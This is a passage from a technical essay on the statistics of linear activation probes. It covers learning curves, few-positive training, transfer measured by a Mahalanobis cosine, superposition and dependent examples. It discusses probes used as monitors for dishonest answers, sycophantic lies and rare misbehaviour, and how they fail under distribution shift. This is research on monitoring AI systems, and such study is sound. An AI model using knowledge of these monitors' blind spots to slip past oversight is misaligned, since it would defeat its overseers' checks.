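On the Gaussian curve, the gain over chance grows as √n when labels are few, and the distance to the floor shrinks as 1/n when there are many. Wu and Wei's form uses one exponent, g, for both ranges, so it cannot reproduce this curve exactly. For a floor of 0.07, the best local value of g is about 0.6 when n is between a hundredth and a tenth of d/|m|², about 0.8 over the next tenfold increase, and close to 1 after that. The last-token probe's exponent of 0.61 therefore indicates slower learning than a Gaussian curve would give, but the difference is modest, and the fit missed the measured errors by 0.025 on average.

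The mismatch is much larger for the number of labels. Wu and Wei's constants imply that the last-token probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gets halfway to its floor with about 110 labels. The equal-variance formula gives about 1,100, using the model's 3,584 coordinates and the floor of about 0.12 from the fitted size law. Fitting logistic regression instead of the difference of means would not remove this mismatch, because the difference of means is already the best method for this kind of noise.

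Unequal variances are a likely explanation. If the signal lies in directions with high variance, a ridge penalty can suppress thousands of weaker directions, leaving the probe with far fewer than 3,584 effective dimensions to estimate. The Gaussian formula for a general covariance might therefore give the right number, but Wu and Wei did not report the covariances needed to check this.

The measured curves are also a weak test of double descent. Wu and Wei chose among eight penalties for each last-token probe, and the formulas predict no peak at n = d when the penalty is well tuned to the data. A smooth curve is consistent with the theory, but many other theories would predict one too.

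### What a floor or a slow curve could mean

The Gaussian model predicts a non-zero floor whenever the classes overlap along the best direction. If the scores are Gaussian, the streaming probe's floors of 0.18 and 0.056 correspond to signal-to-noise ratios of 1.3 and 2.2. More labels cannot raise these ratios, but a different layer or a larger model might.

Wrong labels also put a floor under the measured error. If a probe ranks every example perfectly by its true class but 5 per cent of the labels in each class are wrong, the measured error is 0.05. In Wu and Wei's dataset of harmful requests, a model-based check flagged 5.26 per cent of pairs as doubtful. If one label in each flagged pair were wrong, label errors alone would produce a floor of about 0.026. Wu and Wei suspect that noisier labels explain why the policy-violation dataset fitted their size law less well.

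A third cause is that the model represents the property nonlinearly. A linear probe cannot read the nonlinear part, no matter how many labels it is trained on. In the ridge formulas, that part behaves like noise, so it raises the error floor and slows convergence to it. Training a small nonlinear classifier on the same activations would help distinguish this cause from overlapping classes.

A probe's error can fall slowly with more labels even in a purely Gaussian model. Suppose the variance of the activations along principal component i falls as a power of i, and the part of the target's variance carried by that component falls as i^(−b). With little noise and almost no penalty, a ridge probe with n labels learns roughly the n strongest components. The signal it misses is then proportional to n^(1−b), as long as b is not too large. A hundred times as many labels reduce the error by a factor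 of 10 if b is 1.5, but only by a factor of 2.5 if b is 1.2. Loureiro and colleagues confirmed curves of this type in simulations with Gaussian features.

An error curve that is still falling slowly can look as if it has reached its floor. Wu and Wei estimate the floor, E, from the error at a million labels, so their estimate could include error that more labels would remove. The measured covariance could help tell the two cases apart, because the theory predicts further slow gains if much of the difference between the class means lies in low-variance directions.

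### Very few positive examples

Monitors for rare behaviour may be trained on only a few positive examples and thousands of negative ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) compares probes trained on such imbalanced data with probes trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The probes detected spam from Gemma-2-9b activations, using 1,750 negative examples, and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B activations, using 340.

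With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, averaged over the five best probes. Recall at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate rose by 0.093 for spam and 0.034 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gains fell to 0.000 for spam and 0.007 for dishonesty.

The Gaussian formula explains why extra negatives help only up to a limit. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, estimation adds d(1/n₊ + 1/n₋) to the score variance of a difference-of-means probe. With 10 positives, going from 10 negatives to an unlimited number would remove half of this noise, the same improvement as doubling both classes.

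The gain depends on the number of dimensions, d. With |m| = 2, d = 4,096 and 1,750 negatives, the formula predicts an AUROC gain of 0.06 at both 10 and 100 positives, which does not match the spam result. With d = 400, it predicts 0.06 at 10 positives and 0.005 at 100, which is close to the measured pattern. The match is only suggestive, because I chose these values of |m| and d for illustration and the five best probes were of several types. Still, like the Qwen2.5 curve, it points to an effective number of dimensions in the hundreds.

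Tyagi and Heimersheim also generated extra positive examples with a language model. Doubling the positives with these raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real ones, but expanding them tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse. The Gaussian formula assumes independent examples, and near-copies of a few originals reduce estimation noise far less than new examples do. Larger Qwen3 models generally needed fewer positives, in line with Wu and Wei's finding, though there were exceptions. Spam is an easy concept for these models, so subtler kinds of misbehaviour may need many more examples.

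### Predicting a curve from measured activations

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, came closest to predicting learning curves from activations. The study fitted 492 curves for probes trained on synthetic conversations and tested on 14 other datasets. The probes targeted three concepts: high-stakes situations, harmful replies and failures to follow instructions. They needed a median of 22 examples to reach half the gain for the first two concepts and 164 for the third.

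Checkervarty then tried 118 possible predictors of the number of examples needed, most of them measured on the activations of Gemma-3-27B. None did better than using the average for the concept. The Fisher ratio, a measure of class separation, had a rank correlation of only −0.18 with the number needed. The best predictor was the half-gain size of a probe trained on the test distribution itself, with a correlation of 0.60, but its errors were larger than those of the concept average.

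This is evidence against simple rules such as "better separated classes need fewer labels", but it is weak evidence against the Gaussian formulas. There were only 14 datasets, and the training examples came from a different distribution than the test examples. The formulas also use the whole covariance together with class separation, and Checkervarty did not calculate a full curve from both.

### Calibration remains untested

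The theory predicts that logistic probes with little or no penalty are overconfident. None of these language-model studies measured whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. They mainly report AUROC, accuracy and recall, which do not reveal overconfidence.

The test would be easy to add. A researcher would fit a second logistic regression that predicts held-out labels from the probe's log-odds alone. A slope of 1 means the log-odds have the right scale, and a slope below 1 means the probe is overconfident. In the earlier example from Sur and Candès, with five training examples per coordinate and no penalty, the predicted slope is about 0.4. For a model with 3,584 coordinates, that ratio requires 17,920 labels, which is well within the range of Wu and Wei's datasets. A tuned penalty should bring the slope closer to 1, so the test needs to include unpenalised probes.

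### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have predicted a probe's learning curve from a language model's measured means and covariance and then checked the prediction on probes of the same model. The image experiments ran the equivalent test for ridge regression. Work on language models has either developed theory without measuring covariances or measured learning curves without predicting them from theory.

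Wu and Wei's truth dataset and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model would be suitable for the experiment, which has five steps.

1. Fix one layer and token position, and use only one example from each pair so that the examples are independent. Set aside 100,000 labelled activations for estimating the class means and within-class covariance. With 3,584 coordinates, the remaining bias is small: a true Fisher signal-to-noise ratio of 2 would come out as about 2.07, and a standard correction removes most of that.

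2. Calculate curves for the difference-of-means probe and for ridge regression at several fixed penalties, including zero, from 32 to 50,000 labels. Record the predicted squared error, signal-to-noise ratio, accuracy and AUROC separately, along with a margin of error that would count as success. The prediction for unpenalised least squares is the most distinctive, because its AUROC should fall close to 0.5 at 3,584 labels and then recover.

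3. Train real probes on fresh examples, with at least 20 random training sets at each size, and test them on examples that played no part in the estimates. With 36,000 test examples, chance variation in the AUROC from the test set is only about 0.002.

4. Train the same probes on Gaussian surrogate data generated from the estimated means and covariances. If the surrogate probes match the formula and the real ones do not, the Gaussian assumption is at fault. If both miss it, the cause is more likely the approximation for finite n and d.

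5. Compare the results with simpler predictions, including the equal-variance formula and a curve of Wu and Wei's form fitted to the smallest training sets. A theory that needs a covariance matrix should beat a three-parameter fit.

A second version would test whether the prediction is useful in practice, since a researcher who already has 100,000 labels has little need of one. It would estimate the covariance from unlabelled activations and the class difference from only a few hundred labels, correcting for noise in the estimated difference. This version could fail even if the first succeeds, because the predicted curve depends on how the class difference is spread over thousands of directions, and a few hundred labels may be too few to estimate that.

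The experiment requires little storage or computation. The 100,000 activations take up about 0.7 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, and the formulas need only one eigenvalue decomposition of a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix.

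## Predicting how a probe transfers to new data

Researchers have tested a Gaussian formula for how well a trained probe works on a new dataset, though nobody has yet tested a predicted learning curve on a language model. Two papers from 2026 found that a single number, calculated from the probe's direction and the new data, predicts the probe's AUROC on that data almost perfectly. The second paper derived this relation from the formula Φ(ratio/√2).

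### A cosine weighted by the data

Researchers usually compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions. The cosine can mislead in a space with thousands of coordinates, because it includes weights on directions along which the activations barely vary. Suppose two probes both have weight 1 on a direction with variance 1. Each also has its own random weights, whose squares sum to 9, on thousands of directions with variance 0.001. The cosine between the probes is about 0.1, yet the probes give almost the same scores.

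The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by weighting the comparison with a covariance matrix T:

uᵀTv / √(uᵀTu × vᵀTv).

If T is the overall covariance of a dataset, the numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the scores on that dataset, which is 0.99 in the example.

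Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found a real case where the plain angle is misleading. Tsatsos took probes that separated safe from unsafe prompts in four base models and applied them unchanged to later models trained from them. The direction between the two class means had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on the same set of prompts changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

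Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used the Mahalanobis cosine to explain why truth probes in Llama-3.3-70B transfer to some datasets and not others. They trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked on the other four. The probes failed on sycophantic lies, where the model replaces its own answer with the user's, with AUROCs of about 0.55. They also failed when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that true statements, rather than false ones, went against the user's expectations.

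For each pair of datasets, the paper compared the transferred probe with a reference probe trained on the target dataset. A linear function of the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 per cent of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

### Why the relation is almost a straight line

Ying and colleagues derive this result in the follow-up paper. Suppose the two classes in the new dataset are equally common, with mean difference δ and average within-class covariance Σ. Each class mean lies δ/2 from the centre, so the overall covariance is T = Σ + δδᵀ/4. Let w be the transferred probe and s its signal-to-noise ratio on the new data. The reference direction is the Fisher direction for the new data, v = Σ⁻¹δ, whose signal-to-noise ratio is z. If w is scaled so that wᵀΣw = 1, then w·δ = s.

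1. Since Σv = δ and δ·v = z², the covariance between the two scores is wᵀTv = s + sz²/4 = s(1 + z²/4).
2. The variance of the transferred probe's score is wᵀTw = 1 + s²/4.
3. The variance of the reference's score is vᵀTv = z² + z⁴/4 = z²(1 + z²/4).

Dividing the first by the square root of the product of the other two gives the Mahalanobis cosine:

c = (s/z) × √((1 + z²/4)/(1 + s²/4)).

This step uses only means and covariances, so it holds for any distribution. When z is large, the reference separates the classes so widely that its scores are practically the labels, so c approaches s/√(4 + s²), the correlation between the probe's scores and the labels (coded +1 and −1).

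The Gaussian assumption enters when s is converted into an AUROC. Solving the large-z formula for s gives s = 2c/√(1 − c²), so the AUROC is Φ(√2c/√(1 − c²)). As s grows, the AUROC and the cosine level off in similar ways, so plotting one against the other gives a much straighter curve.

| Mahalanobis cosine c | Signal-to-noise ratio s | AUROC | Straight line 0.5 + 0.564c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
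| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 2.67 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 4.13 | 0.998 | 1.01 |

The slope of the curve at c = 0 is 1/√π, or 0.564. It rises to 0.63 at s = √2 and then falls towards zero as the AUROC approaches 1.

### A case with two coordinates

The earlier two-coordinate example can serve as the new dataset. Its class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and its Fisher direction is (1, −1), which has a ratio of 2. The overall covariance matrix T has variances 5 and 3 and covariance 3.

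Suppose two probes trained elsewhere have directions (1, 0) and (0, −1). Each is at 45 degrees to the Fisher direction, so both have an ordinary cosine of 0.71. The first probe's scores have covariance 2 with the reference's scores, and the variances are 5 and 2, so its Mahalanobis cosine is 2/√10 = 0.63. The second probe's covariance with the reference is zero, so its Mahalanobis cosine is also zero. On the new data, the first probe has an AUROC of 0.76, while the second probe's scores are only noise and give an AUROC of 0.5.

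The large-z formula would give a cosine of 0.45 for the first probe, but the reference's ratio of 2 is too small for that formula to apply. Datasets with different class separations therefore fall on different curves unless all the separations are large.

### The test on language models

Ying and colleagues used ten datasets on truthfulness, six on gender classification and eight on general language tasks such as sentiment and topic. They tested four layers of Llama-3.3-70B and one middle layer each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They split each target dataset in half. They used one half to calculate the covariance and fit a logistic regression as the reference, and the other half to measure the transferred probe's AUROC.

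| Condition | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layers 20, 50 and 65, truthfulness | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.42 to 0.63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, gender | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, general tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |

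The correlations between coordinates are essential to the prediction. When Ying and colleagues kept only each coordinate's variance and set the covariances to zero, R² for the general tasks fell from 0.94 to 0.002. With the full covariance, replacing the logistic reference with the Fisher direction from the theory raised R² from 0.94 to 0.98.

R² is a lenient test because it would be high for a straight line of any slope. Two other results are stronger evidence for the Gaussian formula. The fitted slopes were close to 0.564 and mostly slightly below it, as expected when some probes are on the flat part of the curve. The measured AUROCs were also close to Φ(s/√2), a curve with no constants to fit.

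### How Gaussian the scores were

Ying and colleagues measured the shape of the score distribution within each class for all their probes and target datasets. Skewness was within 0.5 of zero in 73 per cent of cases, and kurtosis was within 1 of the Gaussian value in 79 per cent. Most of the very high kurtosis values came from the dataset of sycophantic lies.

Departures of this size hardly affect the AUROC, which depends only on the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one. If both classes are equally skewed and equally spread out, the skewness cancels in the difference. If both have a kurtosis of 4 instead of 3, the difference has a kurtosis of 3.5. Under the Edgeworth expansion, a standard correction to the normal distribution, this changes the AUROC by about 0.01 at most. Skewness of 0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other changes it by up to about 0.02.

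The relation also stayed nearly linear in simulations with much heavier tails. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports results for five simulated distributions, including Student-t distributions with 3 and 2.5 degrees of freedom. R² was between 0.957 and 0.999 for the Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 for the ordinary cosine.

But the line can differ from the one the Gaussian formula predicts. If the scores in each class follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the exact AUROC at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 is 0.83, while the Gaussian formula predicts 0.76. The slope at c = 0 is 0.80 instead of 0.564. A straight line in heavy-tailed data therefore doesn't guarantee that the Gaussian formula gives the right AUROC.

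### When the relation breaks down

The derivation predicts four failures, and Ying and colleagues confirmed two on real activations and two in simulations.

Replacing T with the within-class covariance Σ makes the cosine exactly s/z. The cosine then no longer levels off as s grows, so the AUROC follows an S-shaped curve. R² on the truthfulness data fell from 0.98 to 0.83.

R² fell to 0.79 when the reference was a difference-of-means probe, and the two-coordinate case shows why. The difference-of-means direction there is (1, 0). The probe (0, −1) has an AUROC of 0.5, but its Mahalanobis cosine with that direction is −0.77 because the two coordinates share noise. With a Fisher reference v, this noise cancels out of the covariance between the two scores, because Σv = δ.

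When class separations are small, each dataset has its own slope. In a simulation with z between 0.1 and 2, the points for each dataset lay on a line, but a single line fitted to all the points had an R² of only 0.67.

Class imbalance changes the slope too. If a fraction π of the examples is positive, the factor ¼ in the formulas becomes π(1 − π), which is 25 times smaller at π = 0.01. When Ying and colleagues simulated datasets with between 0.4 and 50 per cent positives, R² fell to 0.84. This matters for monitors of rare behaviour, but a researcher who has labels can easily correct for it by calculating Σ + δδᵀ/4 directly, which gives both classes equal weight.

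### Class separations that are too large

All the language-model datasets appeared to satisfy the condition on class separation. The estimates of z ranged from 22 to 2,725. Even the smallest, taken literally, would imply almost perfect classification.

Like the earlier estimates for layer 33, these values almost certainly reflect overfitting. The halves used for fitting had at most about 2,000 examples, while the activations had between 3,584 and 8,192 coordinates. The estimated within-class covariance is therefore zero in thousands of directions and has no inverse. Ying and colleagues added 10⁻⁶ to every variance to compute the Fisher direction. If they did the same when calculating z, its size depends mainly on that constant. Labels assigned by coin flip would then give a z of about 350 for 2,000 examples with 8,192 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average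 estimate for the truthfulness datasets at layer 33 was 285.

Held-out performance suggests much smaller values. The probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on their own datasets, which for Gaussian scores means a ratio of at least 2.3. An AUROC of 0.999 would mean 4.4. If the true separations were this size, the slopes would be 9 to 24 per cent below the large-z limit, and the lines would differ visibly between datasets.

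Overfitting probably explains why they shared one line instead. A reference that fits its training half perfectly gives every positive example there one score and every negative example another. Its Mahalanobis cosine with a transferred probe, calculated on the same half, then exactly equals the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels. This is the large-z formula, whatever the true separation. Overfitting does not inflate this correlation, because the transferred probe was trained on other data. The argument is exact for a Fisher reference without regularisation and approximate for logistic regression, but the two references gave cosines that differed by less than 0.07 on average.

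The reported fit is therefore sound but less surprising than it looks. In effect, Ying and colleagues measured how well a probe's scores correlate with the labels on half of a dataset and used this to predict its AUROC on the other half. Anyone with those labels could calculate the AUROC directly. The results are good evidence that Φ(ratio/√2) predicts AUROC well for language-model probes once the ratio is known. They don't show whether the large class separations are real, or how a probe improves with more data.

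The method would be more useful without target labels. It needs them only to find the reference direction, because the overall covariance T can be calculated from unlabelled activations. Ying and colleagues suggest finding that direction with an unsupervised method, but they have not tested this. A separate test could calculate the cosine on activations that the reference probe did not train on. The probe's scores would no longer match the labels perfectly, and the relation might change.

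### Agreement on the line

An earlier theory works without target labels, but it requires many classifiers and a particular kind of shift. Researchers had noticed that when they tested many models on a new dataset, the new accuracies often fell on a straight line against the old ones, after applying Φ⁻¹ to both. The rate at which two models make the same prediction often follows the same line. Since measuring agreement takes no labels, a researcher can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate new accuracies from old ones.

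Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, explain this for linear classifiers and two Gaussian classes. If the shift multiplies the class means by α and the noise by γ, every classifier's accuracy follows

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

When the class means shrink by half, for example, an accuracy of 0.98 becomes 0.85 and one of 0.84 becomes 0.69.

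The agreement between two classifiers depends on their accuracies and on the Mahalanobis cosine between them, here computed with the within-class covariance. Agreement follows the accuracy line only if these cosines fall in a certain range, which narrows as the shift grows. The cosines between independently trained classifiers vary little and usually stay within this range when many directions have equal variance, but they vary widely and many fall outside it when a few directions account for most of the variance.

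Baek and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on the representations of CLIP, an image model, and applying them to 19 kinds of corrupted images. Accuracy and agreement both followed a linear trend for most corruptions, but agreement was less linear for six. With added Gaussian noise, R² was 0.93 for accuracy and 0.78 for agreement. The covariance eigenvalues fell off faster where agreement was less linear, as the theory predicts.

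Language-model activations may be a hard case for this method. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that its data has an effective dimensionality below 100, in a space with 8,192 coordinates. Many shifts also do more than rescale the classes. For example, a shift from factual errors to sycophantic lies changes the direction of the class difference, so accuracy no longer follows the exact line.

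### Why a new shift is still unpredictable

A probe's ratio on new data depends on the δ and Σ of that data, which can't be determined from the training data. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the new data differ only in having no covariance between the coordinates. The Fisher probe (1, −1) relied on that covariance to cancel noise, so its AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.70, while the difference-of-means probe stays at 0.76.

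A similar effect may explain a result in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026), which moved probes between six models by rotating one model's activations onto another's, using 600 unlabelled sentences to find the rotation. Difference-of-means probes transferred best, and stronger covariance corrections made transfer worse. On the TruthfulQA dataset, removing the remaining correction lowered the AUROC on the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it on the new model from 0.81 to 0.82. The Fisher direction of the target data is the right reference for measuring transfer, but a Fisher probe fitted to other data is not always the best one to transfer.

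Recent studies show how much the drop depends on the shift. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four models to detect wrong answers to medical exam questions, then changed one feature of the data at a time.

| Change | Mean drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | 0.03 |
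| Same facts in a different writing style | 0.10 |
| New exam questions (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| New exam questions (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

Question format did not explain the drop on MedMCQA. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the probes partly rely on the structure of the training dataset. They also found that the probes' raw probabilities were severely miscalibrated, which fits the earlier prediction for logistic probes with few examples per coordinate.

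Transfer across languages can be worse. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, used probes to predict language learners' proficiency from essays in nine datasets and seven languages. Agreement with the true levels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.59 on held-out essays from the training datasets and 0.38 on datasets the probes had not seen. On the unseen datasets, the probes were only 0.04 better than a baseline that used text, sentence and word length. Nonlinear probes failed in the same way, so choosing a better direction would probably not have fixed this.

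A high score on the original data does not show that a probe will transfer to new data. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy, but differences in task format explained the whole result. The class difference δ in such a dataset is mostly a difference in format, and it can disappear when the format changes.

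Successful transfer can also mislead, because two probes with the same AUROC may detect different things. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes for rhetorical questions on two social-media datasets, and the probes transferred with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.8. But when probes from different datasets ranked the same questions, the overlap between their top-ranked examples was often below 0.2, where 1 means identical lists.

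Under the Gaussian model, probes with these AUROCs can have such a low overlap. Suppose two probes each have an AUROC of 0.8 and make independent errors within each class. Their scores have a correlation of 0.26, and their top fifths have an overlap of 0.18. Yao and colleagues read the top-ranked questions and found that some probes responded to a rhetorical stance across a whole argument and others to the wording of a single question. A new dataset could contain only one of these features, so one probe might keep working while the other failed.

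Labeling some of the new data is the reliable way to measure how well a probe transfers. With 100 examples per class, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.03, which is small enough to detect a drop like the one on MedMCQA.

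## What a trustworthy theory of reading representations would need

Gaussian formulas take the mean and covariance of the activations as given, so researchers have to measure both again for each layer and dataset. The formulas don't explain why a concept has a particular direction, how the next layer will change the distribution, or what happens when concepts appear in new combinations. A theory that researchers could trust on new data would have to start from the features a model stores. It would also need to handle examples that aren't independent of each other and concepts that lie on curves, and to address whether the model uses what a probe reads.

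### Features instead of noise

A Gaussian model treats everything in the activation apart from the concept as noise, while the main alternative treats it as other concepts. Suppose a model has F features with unit-length directions aⱼ, and the activation is the sum of zⱼaⱼ, where zⱼ is the strength of feature j. Only k features are active (non-zero) in any one text, so F can be much larger than the number of coordinates d. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied it in small networks and linked it to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long, mostly zero vector from a few measurements.

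A probe for one feature also picks up interference from the other active features. Two random directions in d dimensions have an inner product of about 1/√d, so k active features of strength 1 add interference with a standard deviation of about √(k/d). With k = 100 and d = 4,096, the standard deviation is about 0.16. A probe for a feature that is either absent (0) or present (1) then has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 6.4 and an AUROC above 0.9999.

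The interference can be Gaussian even though the features are not. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for random Gaussian directions, the scores of the inactive features are exactly independent Gaussians with equal variance, given the length of the activation. In simulations from *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026), a Gaussian approximation to the interference predicted the rate of reading errors well when errors were rare.

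Superposition also suggests where the failures described earlier could come from:

- If one other feature overlaps strongly with the probe, the scores can have two humps. A feature that is active in half the texts and has an inner product of 0.6 with the probe would account for 79 per cent of the interference variance in the example.
- If the number of active features varies between texts, so does the size of the interference. This gives the heavy tails of the random-length model, with the random scale multiplying only the noise.

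### When a linear probe can read the features

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility is the stronger claim that every feature has a probe whose score stays within a small error ε of the feature's true strength.

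Reading all F features linearly, whichever k are active, provably requires the dimension d to be at least of order (k²/log k) × log(F/k), and order k² log F is enough. The second bound holds because random directions have pairwise inner products below ε/k once d is of order (k/ε)² log F, so k active features add at most ε of interference. Nonlinear methods need only order k log(F/k). Adding a bias and an increasing activation function to the linear probe doesn't remove this gap.

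*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between linear and nonlinear recovery with a million features, 100 of them active. Nonlinear recovery would need about 920 coordinates and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical transformer has 4,096. Both estimates set the unknown constants in the bounds to 1, so they show how the requirements scale, not whether a particular model is large enough.

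The k² requirement comes from demanding success for the worst possible set of active features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of active features can be of order d/log F if the active set is random and the directions are spread evenly with small inner products, but only of order √d in the worst case. Similarly, Vompa proves that when the directions are random, order k log F coordinates are enough for any fixed active set with high probability, as long as any additional noise shrinks like 1/√log F.

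The table applies these results to a million features with 100 active, each of strength 1.

| What a linear probe must read correctly | Coordinates | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, with an AUROC of 0.99 | 1,100 | Gaussian interference |
| All features at once, for most random active sets | about 5,000 | Formula of Li and colleagues |
| All features at once, with 99% probability, for a fixed active set | 15,300 are enough | Guarantee of Vompa |
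| All features at once, for every active set | 38,000 are enough | Ivanitskiy and colleagues, if directions with exactly equal overlaps exist at this size |

Reading one concept takes far fewer coordinates than the theorems about reading all concepts require. But a good AUROC doesn't make a feature easy to pick out among a million. With 4,096 coordinates and a threshold of 0.5, probes for all the features would raise about 690 false alarms per text, while only 100 features are present. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would leave about four false alarms and three misses per text.

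These theorems mostly assume that directions are random or evenly spread, but a trained model may give related concepts similar directions. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together. A probe trained on such text may fail on "Christmas in July". Barin-Pacela and colleagues show in simulations that a linear probe can be perfect on its training distribution and still fail on new combinations of features.

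Such failures can also occur without superposition. Suppose feature 1 appears in training only together with feature 2, and the negative examples contain features 2 and 3. The difference of means is then a₁ − a₃. A new text with features 1 and 3 lies on the decision boundary, even if all three directions are orthogonal.

The largest gap is that nobody knows the feature directions of a trained language model. Researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few features at a time. In simulations where the true directions were known, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the directions these networks learned were substantially wrong. Given the true directions, a standard nonlinear method recovered the features almost perfectly, even when they appeared in new combinations.

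*Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (Liu, 2025) shows that if a function is a sum of nonlinear responses to individual directions, an algorithm can find those directions by querying the function at chosen inputs, even when there are more directions than coordinates. This is encouraging, but no one has yet shown that a transformer layer is close enough to such a sum for the result to apply.

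### How layers change the distribution

A theory should also predict the distribution of activations at one layer from that at the previous layer. *Reachability and Asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer Dynamics* (Alcalde, Ji and Zuazua, 2026) does this for a simplified transformer with infinitely many tokens and continuous depth.

In their model, Gaussian tokens stay Gaussian for the following reason.

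1. A token x attends to a token y with a weight proportional to exp(yᵀBx), where B is a matrix of attention parameters.
2. If the tokens are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, multiplying their density by this weight gives another Gaussian. It has the same covariance, and its mean is μ + ΣBx.
3. Attention therefore adds V(μ + ΣBx) to the token, where V is a second parameter matrix. This is a linear function of x plus a constant.
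4. If the feed-forward layer is also linear plus a constant, the whole update has this form, and such an update maps a Gaussian to a Gaussian.

Two equations describe how the mean and covariance change with depth. The covariance stays bounded when V is negative definite and B is positive definite, but it can diverge at a finite depth when both are positive definite.

The model has no normalisation or multiple attention heads, and its feed-forward layers are linear. With a ReLU feed-forward layer, Alcalde and colleagues prove only that the distribution stays close to the Gaussian prediction for a short depth, if the initial covariance is small enough.

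A mixture of Gaussians does not stay a mixture of Gaussians after an attention layer, which is a problem for surrogates with one Gaussian per class. Suppose a single coordinate x has two equally common clusters with means μ and −μ, each with variance s². Attention then adds V(s²Bx + μ tanh(μBx)) to x. The tanh term is nonlinear, so the clusters are no longer Gaussian after the layer. The distortion is slight if the clusters are so far apart that tanh(μBx) is close to 1 or −1 throughout each of them. A per-class surrogate may therefore work better for well-separated token clusters than for overlapping ones.

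The theory also differs from probing in the data it describes. Its Gaussian describes the tokens within one very long input, while a probing dataset usually has one activation from each of many texts. If the mean and covariance differ between texts, the pooled activations form a mixture even when the tokens of every text are Gaussian.

Alcalde and colleagues also fed random Gaussian tokens into two pretrained models, the text encoder ModernBERT and the image model Tiny-DeiT. The activations stayed close to a matched Gaussian through the early and middle layers and moved away from it in later ones. This shows that the early and middle layers keep an approximately Gaussian input approximately Gaussian, but real text starts as a discrete set of embeddings. One of their two distance measures also averages over random directions, along which activations tend to look Gaussian even when their full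 distribution is not. A theory of probes would need to make predictions for the direction that carries the label, with real text as the input.

### Examples that are not independent

The probe formulas assume that the noise in each example is independent. But many datasets are built from a few templates, such as "The city of X is in Y", and examples from the same template share part of their noise.

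Suppose each template produces g examples, all of one class, and the noise in any two of them has correlation ρ. Averaging n such examples reduces the noise only as much as averaging

n/(1 + (g − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 512 examples from 16 templates and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 125. The predicted accuracy of a difference-of-means probe with |m| = 2 and d = 4,096 falls from 0.88 to 0.75. Producing more examples from the same templates hardly helps, because the effective size can never exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 160 here.

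The same formula applies to probes trained on every token of a text. If ρ = 0.1 between tokens of the same text, 20,000 activations from 100 texts of 200 tokens each are equivalent to about 960 independent ones.

Dependence between examples can also help. When each pair contains a positive and a negative version of the same question, as in Braun's data, the noise they share cancels in the difference of means. A within-pair correlation of ρ = 0.5 halves the estimation noise and raises the predicted accuracy at 512 examples from 0.88 to 0.92.

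If training and test examples share templates, part of the test noise also appeared in training, and the probe's accuracy will look too high. Splitting the data by template avoids this, and the error bars should then treat each template as one unit.

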